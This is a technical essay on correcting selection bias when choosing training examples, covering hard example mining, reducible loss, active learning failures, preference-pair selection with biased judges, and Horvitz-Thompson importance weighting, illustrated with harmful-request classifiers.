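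Fithian and Hastie proved that the corrected estimate has exactly twice the variance of one fitted to all the data, provided that the logistic model is correct and the pilot is accurate in the limit and comes from separate data. The 10,000 requests give the same factor. A label that is harmful with probability p gives p(1 − p) units of information about the log-odds, so the full log contains 10,000 × 0.0099 = 99 units and the 198 kept requests contain 198 × 0.25 = 49.5. The kept requests are 2% of the data and contain half the information, which doubles the variance. Multiplying all the selection probabilities by 5, and giving extra weight to examples whose probability would go above 1, cuts the excess variance from 100% to 20% and keeps about three times as many examples.

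They also tested the method on 350,000 web pages, about 60% of them spam. The rule kept around 10% of the pages. Their theory predicted a little over twice the variance obtained with the full data, compared with five times for a sample with equal numbers of spam and legitimate pages. The measured variances were close to these predictions but slightly higher. The method saves computing time but not labeling money, because the rule needs every example's label to decide whether to keep it.

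### When the model is too simple

The simplest sampling rule that uses the label is to draw equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, whatever their inputs. Epidemiologists call this case-control sampling, where the cases are patients and the controls are healthy people. The log ratio of the two labels' selection probabilities is then the same at every input, so subtracting that constant from the model's log odds corrects for the sampling if the model is correctly specified. Fithian and Hastie show with an invented example that this correction isn't enough when the model is misspecified.

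A rare disease runs in the families of 10% of a population, and half the population eats oatmeal. Oatmeal lowers the risk for people without a family history and raises it for people with one.

| Family history | Oatmeal | Share of population | Log-odds of disease | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 45% | −5 | 0.7% |
| No | Yes | 45% | −10 | 0.005% |
| Yes | No | 5% | −4 | 1.8% |
| Yes | Yes | 5% | −1 | 27% |

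A logistic regression with one coefficient for oatmeal and one for family history can't represent this, because its oatmeal coefficient must be the same in both groups. When fitted to the whole population, it gives oatmeal a coefficient of 1.4, which multiplies the odds of disease by about 4. When fitted to equal numbers of cases and controls, it gives −0.83, which multiplies the odds by 0.44. The sampling rule alone makes oatmeal look protective instead of harmful, and subtracting a constant doesn't correct the coefficient because it changes only the intercept.

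This happens because logistic regression matches probabilities, and a large change in log-odds makes little difference to a probability near zero. In the population, the step from −5 to −10 lowers the risk by less than one percentage point, so it has little effect on the fit, which depends mostly on the people with a family history, who account for 83% of the cases. Equal sampling adds about 4 to all four log-odds. In the sample, the risk for the group at −5 rises from under 1% to around a quarter, while the risk for the group at −10 stays below 1%, so the protective effect among the 90% of people without a family history now dominates the fit.

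Local case-control sampling avoids the reversal if the pilot itself converges to the best available model, but a fixed, poor pilot combined with a misspecified model can still give the wrong answer. *Surprise sampling* (Shen, Chen and Yu, 2020) also favors examples that the pilot gets badly wrong, but it uses importance weights instead of adding the pilot back. Its estimate converges to the best available model even if the pilot is poor and the model is misspecified.

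### Why the highest losses admit no correction

Online hard example mining selects the examples with the highest losses, so once the losses are ranked, every selection probability is either 0 or 1. Suppose 10 of 100 indistinguishable requests are harmful, and a model gives each request a 10% chance of being harmful. The loss is 2.3 on a harmful request and 0.11 on a harmless one, so a rule that keeps the ten highest losses keeps only harmful requests. The shift in the log odds is log(1/0), which is infinite, so no finite correction can cancel it. If 30 of the 100 requests had been harmful, the rule would still have kept ten harmful requests, and the selected set would have looked the same.

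Repeating the selection at every step doesn't recover the true rate either. Training on ten harmful requests raises the model's predicted probability of harm. Once it passes 50%, the harmless requests have the higher loss, so the next ten examples are harmless and push it back down. The probability stays near 50% whether the true rate is 10%, 30% or 60%. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that if the model neglects a class, the loss on that class rises until the rule selects it again. This keeps any class from disappearing, but it balances the losses, and they can balance at a probability far from the true rate.

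In hard-example mining, weighting labels requires a known selection probability above zero for every combination of input and label. A team could meet this requirement by drawing examples at random, with a probability that rises with the loss but never falls below a positive floor.

### Mislabeled examples

Mining also collects mislabeled items, and a few of them can fill much of the chosen set. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 requests are harmful and 9,900 are harmless, that the two groups are easy to tell apart, and that annotators mislabel 1% of each. The pilot assigns the harmful requests a 99% probability of being harmful and the harmless ones a 1% probability. Fithian and Hastie's rule keeps 99 of the 100 mislabeled requests and 99 of the 9,900 correctly labeled ones, so half of the chosen set is mislabeled. A rule that takes the 100 highest losses selects only mislabeled requests. Adding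 back the pilot's log-odds corrects for the first rule's selection and restores the result of training on all 10,000 labels, but it doesn't correct the 1% of labels that are wrong.

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, measured the damage and proposed a different score. Their method trains a second model on a holdout set, a sample from the same source that the main model doesn't train on. Each candidate's score is its reducible loss:

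reducible loss = loss under the current model − loss under the holdout model

A mislabeled request might have a loss of 4.6 under the current model and 4.5 under the holdout model, because neither model learns from clean data to predict the wrong label. Its score is 0.1. A correctly labeled request of a kind the current model hasn't learned yet might have losses of 2.3 and 0.2, for a score of 2.1. An example the current model already handles has a low score because its loss under that model is small. Each training step draws a large random batch and trains on the 10% with the highest scores.

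Mindermann and colleagues compared this with selecting the examples with the highest losses and with uniform sampling. In some runs they changed 10% of the labels at random. The table gives the final test accuracy on image datasets. Clothing-1M is a set of a million web images whose labels already contain many errors.

| Dataset | Highest loss | Uniform | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 87% | 91% |
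| CIFAR-10, 10% of labels changed | 28% | 85% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42% | 54% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% of labels changed | 4% | 50% | 60% |
| Clothing-1M | 65% | 70% | 72% |

Selecting the examples with the highest loss worked well on clean CIFAR-10 but collapsed when 10% of the labels were wrong. It also did worse than uniform sampling on clean CIFAR-100, so label errors are not its only problem. Mindermann and colleagues found that it favors outliers. In a version of CIFAR-100 where 20% of the classes supplied 80% of the images, it picked more images from the rare classes than uniform sampling did, although those classes add little to the average test score.

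Selecting by reducible loss also distorts the label odds less, at least in the example of 100 indistinguishable requests. Suppose the holdout model gives the correct probability of harm, 10%. When the current model gives 5%, the harmful requests have a reducible loss of 0.69 and the harmless ones −0.05, so the rule selects harmful requests and the model's probability rises. When the current model gives 20%, the signs reverse, so the rule selects harmless requests and the probability falls. It settles near the holdout model's 10% instead of 50%, so it is only as accurate as the holdout model, which has to learn the rate from a representative sample.

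Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their selection is also biased, but argue that biased selection can still improve test performance. For safety data, it is unclear how well the method handles rare groups. A holdout set contains few examples of a rare kind of harm, so the holdout model, like the model being trained, does badly on them, and their reducible loss is low. In the test with common and rare classes, the method selected somewhat fewer images from the rare classes than uniform sampling did. The paper's ethics statement leaves open whether minority groups gain or lose from this kind of selection.

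### Hard examples for language models

Recent experiments have given conflicting results on whether language models learn more from hard examples. Two of them used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training favors those that score above the group's average. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) ranked problems by how often the model solved them before training. Under a fixed budget, training on the hardest problems gave gains of up to 47%, while training on easy ones gave very little. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) found the opposite with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the MATH problem set, which is graded from 1 to 5 by difficulty. The model solved 29.0% of level 4 problems after training on only levels 1 to 3, compared with 24.9% after training on all five. Training on a random subset of the same size as the easy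 one did worse than training on the full set, so the shorter training doesn't explain the difference.

Label odds don't explain this disagreement, because each math problem has one correct answer and selecting problems changes only their mix. The two papers may disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. GRPO learns from the contrast between right and wrong answers to the same problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 34% chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, that chance is under 1%, and almost every group of eight answers is entirely wrong, with no contrast to learn from. The difficulty grade printed in a problem set doesn't show which of these cases applies to a particular small model.

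Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the examples in six datasets by difficulty using the answers of thousands of language models instead of human opinion. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers how hard a question is from who gets it right. Neither training only on easy examples nor training only on hard ones gave consistent gains across the whole range of difficulty.

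The cleanest evidence in favor of hard examples comes from translation. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) varied the share of hard sentences in training sets of equal size and measured how often the system translated specialist terms correctly. Averaged over three translation directions, accuracy rose from 78.7% with no hard sentences to 89.9% with only hard ones, and sets with 25% hard sentences achieved 71% of that gain. All the sentences had first passed the same checks for cleanliness and quality, which would remove many of the faulty translations that a difficulty filter might otherwise collect. However, from English into German, the direction closest to the training languages, a set with 75% hard sentences did slightly better than one with only hard sentences.

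## Where active learning fails in practice

In many experiments, spending the same money on labels for randomly chosen examples works as well as active learning or better. Some of these results occur because active learning never labels a region, such as group B in the four-group example. Others occur even when the starting labels are representative, or when the selection rule knows the true boundary.

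### Questions no model can learn

In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested active learning on visual question answering, where a model picks the answer to a question about a picture. They ran eight selection methods with five models on four datasets. The two large datasets, VQA-2 and GQA, had pools of 400,000 and 900,000 questions. The two small ones covered only sports and food, with about 5,000 and 4,000 questions and 20 possible answers each.

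Active selection gave little or no improvement over random selection and sometimes did worse. The starting sets ranged from 5% to 50% of the pool, so a poor start doesn't explain this. On VQA-2, going from half of the labels to all of them raised accuracy by only 2%, so the models could gain little from the remaining questions, whatever order they were added in.

To find out why, the researchers trained a model on the whole pool and recorded the probability it gave to each question's correct answer after every pass through the data. The average of these probabilities shows how well the model learned the question, and their spread shows whether it made any progress. For 25–30% of the questions, both numbers were low, meaning the model got them wrong from the start and did not improve.

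Labeling errors, which earlier work had blamed for such examples, were rare in these datasets. Karamcheti and colleagues looked at 100 randomly chosen hard questions from VQA-2 and GQA, and all belonged to recognizable groups, which the researchers call collective outliers. In VQA-2, the groups were questions that require reading text in the picture and questions that need outside knowledge, such as what a car's hood ornament stands for. In GQA, they were questions with several right answers and questions that take several steps of reasoning.

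Most selection methods favor these unlearnable questions. The model has low confidence in its answers to them, so least confidence and entropy select them. They also look different from the examples labeled so far, so Core-Set selects them too. Labeling them doesn't help the model, which stays uncertain, so the next round selects more of them. In the experiments, the active methods selected the unlearnable questions early and moved on to easier ones only when the unlearnable ones ran low. Random sampling selected unlearnable questions in proportion to their share of the pool.

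Karamcheti and colleagues then ranked all the questions by the product of average and spread and deleted the lowest-ranked ones. With half the pool deleted, active learning was two to three times as label-efficient as random sampling. The gain was smaller when they deleted 25% of the pool, and smaller still at 10%. This supports the diagnosis, but outliers made up at most 30% of the pool, so at least 40% of the questions in the largest deletion were not outliers. The ranking also requires a label for every question in the pool, so it can be used to explain a failure afterwards but not to prevent one.

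A chatbot's content filter could have the same problem with requests whose harmfulness depends on facts outside the text. Someone who asks for a person's home address may be a stalker or a process server, and a filter that receives only the text can't tell which, however many labels it is trained on.

### Too few labels

Uncertainty sampling does badly at the start partly because a model trained on a handful of labels gives unreliable probabilities, which is the usual explanation. According to the analysis in *Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022), uncertain examples are also the wrong ones to label with a small budget, even if the uncertainty is measured well.

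Their argument starts from a simplified learning problem with an easy region that holds 80% of the population and a hard region that holds 20%. The model learns each region separately, and errors in the hard region fall ten times more slowly per label. With m₁ labels in the easy region and m₂ in the hard one, the error is

error = 0.8 · e^(−m₁) + 0.2 · e^(−0.1·m₂)

where the labels are counted in arbitrary units. Random sampling puts 80% of the m labels in the easy region. From there, extra labels in the easy region reduce the error at a rate of 0.8 · e^(−0.8m), and extra labels in the hard region at a rate of 0.02 · e^(−0.02m). At m = 2, the rates are 0.16 and 0.019, so the easy region is the better buy by a factor of eight. At m = 10, they are 0.0003 and 0.016, and the hard region is far better. The two rates are equal at about m = 4.7. Hacohen and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal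 occurs for a broad class of error curves, including those of a pair of linear classifiers.

They turned the result into a selection method for small budgets, called TypiClust:

1. Train a network on the unlabeled pool, without any labels, so that similar images get similar internal representations.
2. Group the pool into as many clusters as there will be labels after this round.
3. From each of the largest clusters that have no label yet, choose the image with the closest neighbors.

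With one to ten labels per class in each round, the standard active learning methods did no better than random selection on several image datasets, and TypiClust did much better. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on unlabeled images and ten labels chosen by TypiClust reached 93.2% accuracy, a reported 39.4% improvement over random selection. With large labeling budgets, TypiClust did worse than the other methods.

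Hacohen and colleagues also tested the usual explanation, that choosing uncertain images fails because the network's uncertainty estimates are unreliable. They trained a network on all the CIFAR-10 labels and used its margins as a reliable measure of uncertainty. A fresh network then started with 10 labels and in each round received labels for the 10 most uncertain images by that measure. It did even worse than with images selected using its own unreliable probabilities. A possible reason is that unreliable scores select something close to a random sample, which does less damage than a set of truly hard images.

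The labeling budget at which uncertain examples become a better choice than typical ones depends on the task, and Hacohen and colleagues left open how to find it. For a complex task, even a large number of labels can count as a small budget. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes SelectAL, which compares a small-budget strategy and a large-budget strategy with random selection and uses the result to decide which kind to apply. SelectAL made the same decisions at every budget when the researchers used a different pair of strategies for the comparison.

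### More features than labels

Uncertain examples can also be poor training data because they lie close to the decision boundary. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang, 2022) proves this for logistic regression with many more input features than labels.

Suppose each request has 1,000 features. The sign of the first one determines the label, and the other 999 are random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A simplified classifier flips the sign of every feature in the negative examples and averages all the labeled examples to get its weights. With 100 labels, the noise doesn't cancel completely, and the noise weights have a combined length of about √(999/100), or 3.2.

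If the labeled requests lie about 3 units from the boundary, the first feature gets a weight of 3. A new request that also lies 3 units from the boundary then gets a score of 9 from that feature, with random noise of about 3.2, and the classifier is wrong about 0.2% of the time. If the labeled requests were instead chosen for being close to the boundary, at 0.1 units, the weight is only 0.1. The same new request then scores 0.3 with the same amount of noise, and the classifier is wrong about 46% of the time.

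When there are far more labels than features, the noise nearly averages out, and points close to the boundary are useful again, as they are in a binary search for a cut-off on a line.

Țifrea and colleagues made the conditions in their proof favorable to active learning. The labels have no errors, the classes are perfectly separable, and the selection rule measures distance from the true boundary instead of an estimated one. Random sampling still does better with high probability if the pool is large, only a small share of active learning's labeled set comes from the random starting sample, and the classes are not too far apart. Its advantage grows as more of the pool lies near the boundary. Experiments on 20 datasets from fields such as finance, chemistry and histology agreed with the theory. Margin sampling did worse than random sampling when labels were scarce but better when they were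 plentiful, and a larger random starting set narrowed the gap.

Many small text classifiers meet these conditions. A common way to build one is to run each text through a language model, use the thousand or so numbers in the model's internal representation as features, and fit a logistic regression to a few hundred labels. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but the CIFAR-10 test with reliable margins suggests a similar result.

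### Training a different model on the chosen examples

A labeled dataset often stays in use longer than the model that chose its examples. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, measured how well a different model performs when trained on those examples. Three text classifiers, a support vector machine (SVM) and two neural networks (a CNN and an LSTM), each chose training examples from four datasets, and then every model trained on every chosen set. The table shows the LSTM's accuracy with 20% of the pool labeled, averaged over ten runs.

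| Dataset | Random examples | Chosen by the SVM | Chosen by the CNN | Chosen by the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 67.2% | 65.1% | 65.8% | 67.0% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 86.7% | 86.3% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Types of question | 71.5% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 73.3% |
| Customer reviews | 68.0% | 66.6% | 66.5% | 66.3% |

The LSTM did better with examples it had selected itself than with random examples on two of the four datasets. With examples selected by another model, it beat random selection in only one of eight cases. Across all the text classification results, which also cover two other ways of scoring uncertainty, active learning beat random selection in 60.9% of cases when the same model selected the examples and trained on them, and in 37.5% when the model changed. The worst transfer was on customer reviews, where a CNN trained on examples selected by a committee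 of LSTMs reached 65.2% accuracy, against 74.1% with random examples.

Lowell and colleagues found that at least one selection method beat random selection for three quarters of the combinations of model, dataset and training-set size. But the best method varied, and a team labeling data for the first time has to pick one in advance. Small design decisions also mattered. Much of the difference between their early results and those of a similar study came from using different pretrained word vectors.

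Active learning worked better for tagging names in text, where it usually beat random selection even when the model changed, by up to about two points of F1.

Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, repeated the transfer test with three pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They tested 72 combinations of dataset, selection method, model used to choose the data and model trained on it, running each from 20 different starting sets up to 1,500 labels. The transferred dataset was significantly better than a random one in 40 combinations, significantly worse in 17, and not significantly different in 15. When the first 500 labels were left out, it was better in 56 and worse in 5.

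Transfer tended to work better when the two models would have chosen similar examples in a similar order. The study measured mismatch by pairing each example in one model's batch with its closest counterpart in the other model's batch from the same round, then averaging the differences in meaning. A larger mismatch went with a smaller gain on all four datasets, but the correlations were weak, between −0.11 and −0.38.

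The selection method affected the mismatch more than the pair of models did. BADGE, which combines uncertainty with diversity, had the smallest mismatch and did significantly worse than random selection in 2 of 24 transfers, compared with 11 for entropy. After the first 500 labels, the counts were 0 for BADGE and 3 for entropy. Jelenić and colleagues suspect that entropy selects similar examples from one part of the decision boundary at a time, and that different models start with different parts. BADGE spreads its choices along the whole boundary from the start, and entropy also covers it with enough labels.

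These results are more encouraging than those of Lowell and colleagues, perhaps because the three language models are much more alike than an SVM and an LSTM. The results are weaker evidence about reusing a dataset with a very different model, such as one many times larger.

### Preference data for language models

Developers train language models on preference data, in which a person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. In online DPO, the model in training writes the candidate answers, so each round produces a new pool of pairs to choose from.

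In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared random and active selection of answer pairs in online DPO. Their active method keeps the prompts where the model's answers have the highest entropy, then selects the pairs of answers to those prompts that the model itself scores furthest apart. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts from two datasets, one of which had separate tasks for harmlessness and helpfulness. Other AI models served as judges, labeling the pairs and measuring the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's. The table shows some of the win rates, averaged over three runs.

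| Task | Model | Judge | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | Beaver-7B | 54.9% | 75.9% |
| Helpfulness | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 62.3% | 64.3% |
| Instruction following | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

Active selection gave no consistent gain, and each round of selection and training took 181 seconds instead of 9. Oh and colleagues suggest that answers written by the current model are already informative enough for random pairs to work well, and that pretraining leaves little for active selection to add. Their experiments don't test this explanation separately.

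Active selection's one benefit was stability. In the Gemma-2B row, random selection lowered the model's accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9, because some runs collapsed, while active selection left accuracy unchanged. The win rate doesn't show these collapses. In one Gemma-2B run, the model gave empty answers to all 16 test prompts while its win rate stayed above 70%. But active selection didn't always prevent a collapse. When Llama-3.2-3B trained on instruction following with a weak judge, it lost 9.4 points of benchmark accuracy on average with active selection and gained 1.1 with random pairs.

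The study tested only one selection method, and a method that also selects for diversity might do better. It also doesn't show whether the result holds for models much larger than 7 billion parameters.

Active selection can do more harm when the judge is biased. Suppose half of the prompts are coding prompts, and a judge model overstates people's preference for longer answers by 10 percentage points on those and understates it by 10 points on the rest. On a random sample the errors cancel, and the judge looks well calibrated. If the selection rule takes 80% of its comparisons from coding prompts, the errors no longer cancel, and the judge overstates the preference for longer answers by an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points.

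*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes a remedy called NAOD, which jointly estimates human preferences and the judge's deviations from them. Some comparisons can't separate the two, because a change in human preferences and a change in the judge's bias would produce almost the same labels. NAOD gives less weight to those comparisons and favors ones that still provide information about human preferences after accounting for the judge's deviations, especially where an error would change the trained model's behavior.

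The test used 17 judges and 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from different models. Budgets ranged from 32 to 512 human labels and from 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Regret is the loss from choosing answers with the learned preferences instead of with a reference model fitted to human votes.

| Selection method | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy in predicting human choices |
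|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Same design, ignoring the cost of estimating the judge's bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Choosing by entropy was worse than collecting no new labels. NAOD reduced regret by 59% compared with random selection, but the two were almost equal at predicting which answers people preferred, so it is unclear how much users would notice. NAOD also needs a model of the judge's bias. Du and colleagues learned this model from 8,575 earlier comparisons labeled by both people and judges. They didn't count these comparisons toward the budget, though every selection method in the test shared them. In a simulation with too little earlier data, the design that didn't account for having to estimate the bias did better than NAOD.

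### When choosing works

Prabhu, Dognin and Singh (2019), in *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification*, provide the strongest counterevidence. They ran 2,304 experiments on eight text datasets of 120,000 to 3.6 million examples, using entropy to choose examples for FastText, a small neural text classifier, and naive Bayes, a simpler statistical method.

The sets chosen with FastText contained the classes in almost equal shares, as the full datasets did. On the four datasets where Prabhu and colleagues made the comparison, the sets also contained 45% to 86% of the support vectors, the examples that fix the boundary of an SVM trained on all the data. Random sets of the same size would have contained 9% to 21%. Runs that started from different random examples chose many of the same examples, with overlaps of 43% to 80% where chance would give less than 4%. The chosen examples were therefore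 biased toward the boundary, and Prabhu and colleagues consider this bias desirable.

Naive Bayes was less reliable. On three of the datasets, sets chosen from different starting points overlapped by only 14% to 16%. Naive Bayes also did worse than random selection when it chose examples in large batches.

The experimental conditions suited active learning. The classes were balanced, and by the end Prabhu and colleagues had labeled between a tenth and a fifth of each dataset, from about 23,000 labels for the smallest to several hundred thousand for the largest. They also assumed that no new kinds of example would appear along the way. The results therefore don't contradict the failures at small budgets, and they provide little evidence about rare classes or missed clusters.

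Active learning can also repair a training set that was skewed from the start. Astronomers who classify variable stars often have labels only for bright, nearby stars from older surveys, while newer surveys record many fainter ones. Richards, Starr and colleagues (2012) let the classifier request labels for stars from the newer survey, which gave it examples of the kinds of star that the old labels had missed. Active learning helped there because the alternative was a badly skewed training set rather than a random sample.

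The evidence favors choosing uncertain examples when there are many labels relative to the number of features, when the model can learn from those examples, and when the same model or a similar one will train on the result. With a small labeling budget, typical or random examples are safer. If the model is likely to change, combining uncertainty with diversity is safer than using entropy alone. Reading 100 of the chosen items is a quick way to check whether they include groups of examples that the model can't learn even with labels.

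Lowell and colleagues point out that a team can find out whether active learning is helping only by labeling a random sample, which is the expense it was meant to avoid. Suppose exactly one of two classifiers is right on 10% of a random test set. With 1,000 test labels, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a one-point gain would be indistinguishable from noise. Detecting it would take about 4,000 test labels, while the training sets in the customer review experiment had about 600 labels.

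## Correcting the skew with importance weights

A team that has labeled a skewed set of examples can still use it to estimate the risk if it knows how likely the selection rule was to pick each example. Survey statisticians developed this method for households and businesses. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed dividing each sampled value by its probability of selection and adding up the results. An item with a 1 in 100 chance of being picked therefore gets a weight of 100. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, explain the weight as the number of units in the population that the sampled unit represents.

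The estimate is correct on average, and the proof takes one line. Let yₖ be the loss on item k and πₖ its selection probability, and let δₖ be 1 if the item is in the sample and 0 if it isn't. The average of δₖ over many possible samples is πₖ, so

E[ Σ δₖ · yₖ / πₖ ] = Σ πₖ · yₖ / πₖ = Σ yₖ

where the sums run over the whole pool. The result holds for any losses and any reason for preferring some items. de Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, credit the method with showing that unequal selection probabilities still allow unbiased estimates, as long as statisticians know the probabilities and none of them is zero.

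### A pool of 10,000 requests

Suppose a pool holds 10,000 requests. An existing classifier is confident about 9,000 of them (the easy ones) and unsure about the other 1,000 (the hard ones). It misclassifies 1% of the easy requests and 30% of the hard ones. A team labels each easy request with probability 1% and each hard one with probability 50%.

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in the pool | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
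| Errors in the pool | 90 | 300 | 390 |
| Selection probability | 1% | 50% | |
| Labels, on average | 90 | 500 | 590 |
| Errors among the labels, on average | 0.9 | 150 | 150.9 |
| Weight | 100 | 2 | |
| Weighted errors | 90 | 300 | 390 |

The true error rate is 3.9%. The raw error rate among the labels is 150.9 out of 590, or about 26%, which is more than six times the true rate. The weighted errors add up to 390, which gives 3.9% again.

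If the team had labeled only hard requests, the weighted estimate would have been 3.0%, because weighting cannot account for the 90 errors in requests that had no chance of selection.

### What the correction costs

The weighted estimate is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling* gives a general formula for the variance of the estimated total. If the team decides on each item independently, *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling*'s formula reduces to

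variance = Σ yₖ² · (1 − πₖ) / πₖ

An error on an easy request contributes 0.99/0.01 = 99 to this sum, and an error on a hard request contributes 0.5/0.5 = 1. The total is 90 × 99 + 300 × 1 = 9,210. Its square root is 96 errors, so the estimated error rate has a standard deviation of 0.96 percentage points. For 590 labels drawn at random from the whole pool, the standard deviation is about 0.8 points. The skewed sample gives a noisier estimate even though it contains 150 errors on average, compared with 23 in the random one.

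Almost all of the noise comes from the easy requests. Each error on a sampled easy request adds 100 to the weighted total, which moves the estimate by one percentage point. The sample has about a 40% chance of containing no such errors, in which case the estimate is near 3%. With one error it is near 4%, and with two it is near 5%.

The same budget of 590 labels can give a much more precise estimate with different selection probabilities. For errors that count as 0 or 1, the variance is lowest when the selection probability is proportional to the square root of the chance of an error. Here that means labeling about 4% of the easy requests (367) and 22% of the hard ones (223). The standard deviation falls to 0.56 points, which random sampling would need about twice as many labels to match. So weighting can beat random sampling, but only if the selection rule includes enough of the easy cases.

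### Importance-weighted active learning

Weights can also correct the training of a classifier. In the four-group example, 100 random labels and 900 labels from around the wrong cut-off at 5 led ordinary training to keep that cut-off. Suppose the pool has 100,000 items and the 900 labels are spread evenly over group C. Each item then has a 0.1% chance of being labeled at random, and each item in C has a total chance of about 18%. Weighting each label by one over its item's chance gives a label in B a weight of 1,000 and a label in C a weight of about 5.5. The cut-off at 5 gets about five labels wrong, with a total weight of about 5,000, while the best cut-off gets about 450 wrong, with a total weight of about 2,500. Weighted training therefore picks the best cut-off.

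Weighted training can still pick the wrong cut-off, because the number of random labels that fall in B varies. This happens when two or fewer fall there, since their total weight is then at most 2,000. The chance of that is about 12%.

Beygelzimer and colleagues built a learning algorithm around such weights, known as IWAL. Items arrive one at a time, and for each item xₜ the learner does the following:

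1. Calculate a probability pₜ from the item and the labels collected so far.
2. Flip a coin that comes up heads with probability pₜ. On heads, request the label and store the example with weight 1/pₜ. On tails, request nothing.
3. Choose the classifier with the lowest weighted loss on the stored examples.

After T items, the weighted estimate of a classifier h's loss is

L_T(h) = (1/T) · Σ (Qₜ / pₜ) · ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ)

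where Qₜ is 1 if the learner requested the label and 0 if it didn't. The coin makes this work for the same reason as in a survey: on average Qₜ/pₜ is 1, whatever the label turns out to be.

#### Choosing the probabilities

Any probabilities above a fixed minimum will do, but poor ones waste labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues' main rule starts with all the available classifiers and discards those whose weighted loss is worse than the best by more than a tolerance Δ. For the next item, it looks at the losses that the surviving classifiers would have under each possible label. The probability of requesting the label is the largest difference it finds:

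pₜ = max over surviving f and g, and over labels y, of ℓ(f(xₜ), y) − ℓ(g(xₜ), y)

The losses are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so pₜ does too. Suppose the loss is the gap between a predicted probability and the label, and the surviving classifiers give a user's request between a 10% and a 30% chance of being harmful. Whichever label is correct, their losses differ by at most 0.2, so the learner requests the label with probability 0.2 and gives it a weight of 5. If the predictions ranged from 20% to 90%, the probability would be 0.7 and the weight about 1.4. If the loss is instead 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the learner always requests the label when any two surviving classifiers disagree and never when they all agree, as CAL does.

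The tolerance is

Δₜ = √( (8/t) · ln( 2t(t+1)·|H|² / δ ) )

where |H| is the number of available classifiers and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 1,000 classifiers and δ = 5%, it is 0.50 after 1,000 items and 0.06 after 100,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, a tolerance of 0.50 discards very little, which is the same weakness that DHM has.

#### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem covers any rule for choosing pₜ that never goes below a minimum p_min. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted estimate for every classifier is within

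(√2 / p_min) · √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / T )

of its true loss. This margin shrinks to zero as T grows, so the learner converges to the best available classifier even if none of the classifiers is perfect. IWAL is therefore consistent, unlike uncertainty sampling. The proof uses the fact that no single item can change the weighted sum by more than 1/p_min, which limits how far the sum can drift from its expected value.

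The guarantee becomes weak when the minimum probability, p_min, is small. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that IWAL needs at most 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning, which is 200 times as many when p_min is 0.1 and 20,000 times as many when it is 0.01. These are worst-case limits, and in their experiments IWAL needed fewer labels than supervised learning.

A second theorem, called a fallback guarantee in the paper, applies to the loss-spread rule and needs no minimum probability. With high probability, the rule never discards the best classifier, and after T items the chosen classifier's loss is within 2Δ of the best classifier's. A learner that sees all T labels has a similar guarantee, and IWAL never requests more than T labels, so it can't do much worse than supervised learning.

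The minimum probability is unnecessary because the learner only has to compare classifiers. If two surviving classifiers' losses on an item differ by 0.2, the probability of labeling it is at least 0.2 and its weight is at most 5, so the weighted difference is at most 1. If the probability is zero, all the surviving classifiers have the same loss on that item, and its label couldn't change their ranking. The label would still matter for estimating the error rate, so labels that are good enough for choosing a classifier may not be enough to measure how often it fails.

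#### Results

On images of handwritten threes and fives, a linear classifier trained with the loss-spread rule did about as well as one trained on all 2,000 labels, using less than a third of them. A simpler version trains ten decision trees on the first tenth of the data and uses the spread of their losses to set the probability of requesting each label, with a minimum of 0.1. The table shows its results on five standard datasets.

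| Dataset | Labels requested | Error with IWAL | Error with all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 40% | 14.1% | 14.5% |
| Letter | 75% | 13.8% | 13.0% |
| Pima | 67.6% | 23.3% | 26.4% |
| Spambase | 44.2% | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| Yeast | 82.2% | 28.8% | 28.6% |

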